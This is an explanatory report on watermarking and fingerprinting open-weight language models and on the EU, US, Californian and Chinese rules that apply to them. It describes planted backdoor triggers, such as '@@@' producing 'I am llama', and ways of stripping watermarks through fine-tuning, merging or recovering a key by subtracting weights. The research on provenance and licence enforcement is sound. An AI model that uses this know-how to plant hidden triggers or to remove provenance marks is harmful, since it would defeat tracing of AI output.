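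A watermark in the weights also has to survive changes to the text. When Bakshi and colleagues had another language model paraphrase the passages, OpenStamp's detector flagged 91% from Llama-2-7B and 79% from Mistral-7B, again at a 1% false positive rate. Without the step that groups similar meanings, it flagged 76% and 73%. Zhao and colleagues tested MarkTune on Llama-2-7B with a different paraphrasing program. At the same false positive rate, their detector flagged 84% of passages after light rewriting but only 27% after heavy rewriting.

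The clearest advance of 2026 concerns merging, which is popular because it combines the skills of several models without further training. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, rehearse the merge during distillation. At every step they mix the student's weights with the original's in a random proportion, α:

θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀.

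Merge-adversarial training calculates the distillation loss for the mixture, θ_M, but uses it to adjust the student, so the student's weights still produce the watermark after dilution.

In their main test, Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked Llama-3.1-8B on German and, separately, on mathematics, then merged the two resulting models equally. With ordinary distillation, the detector flagged 22% of the merged model's German passages and 8% of its mathematical ones at a 1% false positive rate. With merge-adversarial training, it flagged 70% and 53%. The two training methods had produced about the same detection rates before any changes. The problem isn't limited to distilled watermarks, because when they merged a GaussMark model equally with its unmarked original, the true positive rate fell from about 89% to 34%.

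Fine-tuning still greatly weakened the watermark. When the model was fine-tuned on German alone, the detector flagged only 17% of German passages with the new training, compared with 14% without it. Merging two fine-tuned models produced a model with a stronger watermark than either, probably because averaging halves the changes from each round of fine-tuning and so moves the weights back towards the marked model. The watermark stays weak if a user fine-tunes the model without merging it.

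All of these durability tests used models with about 8 billion weights or fewer, far smaller than the strongest open models. Larger models might retain a watermark better or lose it just as fast.

### Was this model copied?

A developer sometimes wants to know whether another model is a copy of its own. Many open models have licences that restrict commercial use or require credit, and a company might fine-tune such a model, rename it and sell access to it as its own work. Evidence that one model derives from another is called a model fingerprint. It can be much easier to get than evidence about a single text, because the developer can query the suspect model as often as it likes.

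One kind of fingerprint is a backdoor watermark, a secret phrase that makes the model give an unusual reply. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mark Your LLM*, trained models to answer "I am llama" when a prompt contained "@@@". Llama-2-7B did so about a third of the time and Llama-3-8B more than 80% of the time. To test a suspect, the developer sends N prompts with the trigger and counts the expected replies, t. If an unrelated model gives that reply with probability p₀, the chance of at least t such replies is

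P(X ≥ t) = Σ_{k=t}^{N} C(N,k) p₀^k (1 − p₀)^{N−k}.

Even a weak backdoor gives strong evidence. If an unrelated model has a 1% chance (p₀) of giving the expected reply to each prompt, it would give 10 or more expected replies to 100 prompts only about 8 times in 100 million.

Xu and colleagues compared these backdoors with distilled text watermarks. They pooled many outputs from each watermarked model so that they could test both methods on whether they identified a copied model. Then they trained the models further on a million samples of web text, adjusting all the weights. The backdoor was still detectable, with a probability of chance far below one in a trillion, but the distilled watermarks were not. The distilled watermarks did survive lighter training, such as instruction tuning, and after training in one language they remained more detectable in others.

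The backdoor probably lasts longer because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so new training does little to change the model's reply to it. A text watermark shifts the odds of words everywhere, and training on nearly any unmarked sentence partly reverses that shift. But because the trigger is so rare, the backdoor is useless for tracing text. An essay or a fake review shows no sign of it unless the person who generated it happened to type the trigger.

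A developer who can download the suspect model can compare its weights with those of the original. Training starts from random numbers, so models that different teams train separately have little in common weight by weight, while a fine-tuned copy usually stays close to its source. In *SAME*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe HuRef, which uses stable properties of the weights, and REEF, which compares the models' internal activity. The developer doesn't have to plant anything in advance, so these methods can also help with models that are already public. Song and colleagues warn that fine-tuning, quantization, pruning and merging can weaken this evidence too. If a company offers only a chat service, outsiders cannot see the model's weights, so the developer has to rely on triggers.

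Song and colleagues' own method, SAME, gives every token a second, secret code and trains the model to handle both. The owner can ask new questions in the secret code instead of relying on a fixed phrase. In a test on classifying film reviews, the model produced the owner's marker in response to every fixed test question. Three of five older trigger methods also scored 100%, and the other two scored 92% and 76%. However, the researchers had trained the older triggers on the film reviews and SAME's on general instructions. They also report that SAME held up against methods designed to remove such marks. SAME is awkward to use for licence enforcement because the owner must feed the secret codes directly into the model's input layer, which an ordinary chat service doesn't allow.

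Xu and colleagues tested the case where people train a model further for their own purposes. Their results are weaker evidence about a company that knows it has copied a model and searches for the trigger. A developer who reveals the trigger in public to prove copying also shows everyone else what to train away, so it would help to plant several triggers and reveal them one at a time.

Even a perfect match would prove only that one model came from the other. The developer would still have to show that the licence forbade what the company did. The company might also plant its own trigger in the downloaded model and claim to be the original author. The developer can guard against that by publishing a hash of its own trigger before releasing the weights, so that it can later prove its trigger came first.

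## What do governments ask of people who release open models, and who objects?

In July 2023, seven American AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or similar tools to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. Three months later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to report on ways of labelling synthetic content, such as watermarking. A separate part of the order required NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, to consult the public and advise the president on the risks and benefits of models with open weights, according to the agency's report *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

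NTIA received 332 comments. Hugging Face mentioned watermarks as something a company can add when it serves a model from its own computers. It described local use as harder to monitor but better for privacy. Context Fund's *NTIA Open Weights Response* supported watermarking because it makes output easier to trace. The group thought developers might be able to mark each copy of a model's open weights, but it advised against making this a default or a legal requirement.

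In its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, or to rule out restrictions later, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. It warned that people can fine-tune safeguards away and then share the altered model. It concluded that in many cases the most effective measures come after the weights are released, such as content moderation by platforms.

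The executive order had limited this inquiry to models with at least tens of billions of weights. At the time, NTIA knew of no open image generator with more than 10 billion. The main American study of open weights was therefore largely about language models, although NTIA reported that people were using smaller models to make sexual abuse imagery and political deepfakes.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology published its report on labelling, NIST AI 100-4, in November 2024, sixteen months after watermarking began as a promise to the White House. The report reviewed signed metadata, watermarks and detectors, and found that each had weaknesses and none was enough alone. Earlier that year, researchers had removed Stable Signature's mark by fine-tuning. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before either report had led to a federal rule requiring developers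 to mark their models' output.

### The EU regulates systems

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who provides an AI system that generates audio, images, video or text to mark the output in machine-readable form and give people a way to detect the mark. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU*, 2026), but providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2.

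The Act exempts much free and open-source AI from its other rules, but not from Article 50, so a free, open-source chatbot must mark its text just like a commercial one. However, Article 50 covers AI systems, and a file of weights is usually only one component of a system.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) confirm that developers who publish a free and open-source model as a component, for others to build into their own systems, have no marking duty. The Commission encourages them to add marking to the model anyway where this is proportionate and feasible, mainly because it would help the companies that build on the model. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to reduce "systemic" risks, and marking may be one of the measures they take. The guidelines are not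 binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### How the code of practice changed

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice on marking, which gives companies that sign it a straightforward way to show that they comply with Article 50. Other companies have to justify their own methods and can expect more questions from regulators.

In December 2025, a group of independent experts published a draft code that went well beyond the Act (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The draft would have required signatories who released open-weight models to build a watermark into the weights during training. They would also have had to prohibit people from removing marks, even under open-source licences. The law firm Cooley pointed out in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking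 Released* (2025) that the Act has exemptions for open-weight models. Slaughter and May, another law firm, pointed out in *Is it all becoming clear* that the Act's duties apply to systems, while the draft also imposed duties on models.

In the glossary, the drafters themselves (Bontcheva and colleagues) call the security of a watermark in downloadable weights "inherently limited", because the developer has to ship the watermarking key with the model, at least implicitly. With GaussMark, for example, anyone who also has the original weights can recover the key by subtracting them from the marked weights.

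The second draft, which the European Commission published in March 2026, dropped the separate measure for open weights and only encouraged developers to add marking to their models. Open-source signatories could tell users about the ban on removing marks in the documentation, without changing the licence. This resolved a conflict, because an open-source licence lets people modify what they download, and forbidding them to remove a watermark would restrict that freedom.

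The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) is weaker again. It still encourages model-level watermarking, but defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary. The ban on removal now covers only metadata, not watermarks. Open-source signatories have to alert users to "this best practice", which the March draft called "this requirement". A sentence in the model's instructions file would probably satisfy this.

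The meaning of a model-level mark also changed. The first draft called for open-weight developers to encode the mark in the weights. In the final code, "model watermarking" means a generation-time watermark, which the system adds while running the model. A lab could follow the code's advice by publishing optional watermarking software with its weights.

The code requires signatories to test their marks against screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, translation, and printing and scanning, and against deliberate attacks. Its list does not include fine-tuning or merging, the two changes that did the most damage to text watermarks in the weights. The code also excuses signatories from keeping the metadata signing key secret when the system runs on a user's own machine and the key can't be stored securely. This exception is realistic, but it makes forged signatures possible.

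Over the three versions, regulators gave up on requiring marks in open weights. The Act's wording may be enough to explain this, since a code meant to help companies comply with Article 50 could hardly add a duty that Article 50 lacks. The technical evidence also supported this change, because no method tested on open language models had survived all the ordinary changes users make.

### Who has to mark what

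Under the Commission's reading, a lab that only posts the weights of an image generator under an open-source licence has no duty to mark anything. It may sign the code voluntarily, so that companies using its model can rely on its watermark. If the lab also runs a website where people generate pictures, it must mark the pictures made there. Its duty is less clear if it packages the weights with a program that anyone can install and use, because the package may count as a system.

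A company that builds an app on open weights and offers it in the EU under its own name is a provider and must mark everything the app generates, even if the company is based elsewhere or the app is free. It can rely on a watermark that the lab put in the weights, but it is still responsible if that watermark doesn't meet the standard. If it fine-tunes the model, it therefore has to check that the watermark still works afterwards or add its own.

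A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A large company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

A private person who downloads the weights and runs them at home is mostly outside the rules. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes don't have to label their deepfakes. The European Commission says this exemption covers deepfakes that individuals share on social media, although other laws, such as those on defamation, still apply. It gives the example of a deepfake on a personal Christmas card, which needs no label, but the system's provider must still have put a machine-readable mark in the picture.

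That works when the person uses an app. Someone who combines downloaded weights with a hobbyist's program may have no provider to rely on. The lab supplied only a component, and the hobbyist may have done the same. The Act's definition of placing a system on the market also requires a commercial activity. None of the Commission's examples of private use involves downloaded weights. The picture can therefore reach social media unmarked and unlabeled without anyone having clearly broken Article 50.

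The exemption ends when the person uses the model for work. A freelance designer who regularly earns money from such pictures must disclose any deepfakes. A company that builds a generator for its own staff is a provider and must mark the output.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act tries to control what happens to a model after its developer passes it on. Under an amendment signed in October 2025, it applies from August 2, 2026 to makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It covers images, video and audio, but not text. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in the output. Their contracts must require licensees to keep the disclosure working, and they must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. This works for a contract between two companies but poorly for a public download, because the developer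 often doesn't know who has the file and cannot take it back. From January 1, 2027, the amended Act also forbids sites that offer models for download from knowingly offering systems that don't add the disclosure. A file of weights may not add one without extra software, so the rule's reach depends heavily on what courts count as a system. The rule puts pressure on sites such as Hugging Face, but people can also share models directly. NTIA gives the example of Mistral, a French company that released a model through the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent. The Act doesn't impose a general duty on people who run a model at home to mark its output, and reaches them mainly through the licence.

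China's labelling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, apply mainly to online services. A company that offers AI generation to the Chinese public must add visible labels in many cases and put a hidden label identifying the service in the file's metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. A company that builds a public service on a downloaded model has the same duties as one that trained its own, but a lab that only posts weights appears to fall outside the rules. China asks more of individuals than the EU does: anyone who posts AI-generated content on a platform must declare it. Platforms must check uploads for hidden labels and warn viewers about unlabelled content that shows signs of AI generation. This last duty matters most for open models because it applies even when content carries no mark, though platforms must rely on detectors that make mistakes. The rules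 also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, or supplying tools for doing so.

### The objections

Open-source developers object most to duties they cannot fulfil. A company that serves a model can monitor its use and block some users, but a developer who has published the weights cannot. In its comment to NTIA, Hugging Face argued that the risks of open models broadly resemble those of other software and depend on the context. It preferred measures that a hosting site can carry out, such as adding warnings, restricting access, and removing models that break its rules. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in easy sharing, but its argument fits the technical evidence better than the first draft of the EU code did, since a site can remove a model built for abuse but cannot keep a watermark in a model that somebody else is fine-tuning.

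The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups, asks more of open-source developers. Its framework of February 2023 divides responsibility among the people who build generators, those who create content with them and those who distribute it. The Partnership counts open-source developers as builders, and it asks builders to make their best efforts to add hidden marks at every stage, including when they train models, because platforms can only show people where content came from if somebody marked it earlier. An open developer can meet the "best efforts" standard even if the mark later disappears. But the framework is voluntary, so developers who don't want to add marks can ignore it, and their models are as easy to download as anyone else's.

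Civil liberties and human rights groups worry that watermarks might also reveal who made something. Many colour printers add nearly invisible dots to each page that identify the machine, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, has long campaigned against them. A watermark that identified the user, or the downloaded copy of a model, could expose an anonymous satirist in the same way. Stable Signature has already shown that each copy can be given its own message. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people document human rights abuses on video, argues that provenance records should show how a piece of media was made, not who made it.

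The EU has largely accepted that argument. The European Commission says in its guidelines that providers should not process information about a work's creator for the purpose of marking it. Under the final code, signatories must also delete content that people submit for checking as soon as the check is over. The first draft would have required signatories to keep logs or fingerprints of generated content where watermarks and metadata fell short, but Bontcheva and colleagues made this optional. A log can identify text after its watermark has gone, so making logs optional protects privacy but makes text harder to trace. The change makes little difference for open models, because people can run them without any company logging the output.

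The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in January 2024 that watermarks would do little against disinformation, because people who want to deceive can remove them or choose a generator that doesn't add them. This is a strong objection to relying on watermarks to catch a state propaganda agency, which has the staff to run an open model. It is a weaker objection to watermarking in general, because plenty of misleading content comes from people who make little effort. NTIA also reported that some researchers think the hard part of a disinformation campaign is distributing the content, not producing it. On their view, platforms that look for coordinated accounts may achieve more than any watermark.

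Supporters of marking reply that marking the most popular services helps even if some models stay unmarked. Most people use an app rather than running a model at home, so a few large companies can mark a large share of AI output. The EU rule has already led to marking outside Europe. In August 2026, Anthropic signed the code and began marking Claude's output worldwide, according to *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some critics said this would make Claude's writing worse, but experts rejected that claim, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

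The reply is convincing for uses such as labelling pictures on social media, where it is useful to catch most of the material and tolerable to miss the rest. But people may start to trust whatever has no mark. In 2020, psychologists led by Gordon Pennycook found that when some false news headlines carried warnings, readers became more likely to believe false ones that didn't. Similarly, as marks become more common on popular services, an unmarked picture from an open model could look more genuine than it does now. Detection tools can reduce this risk if, like OpenAI's, they report the result as inconclusive when they find no mark.
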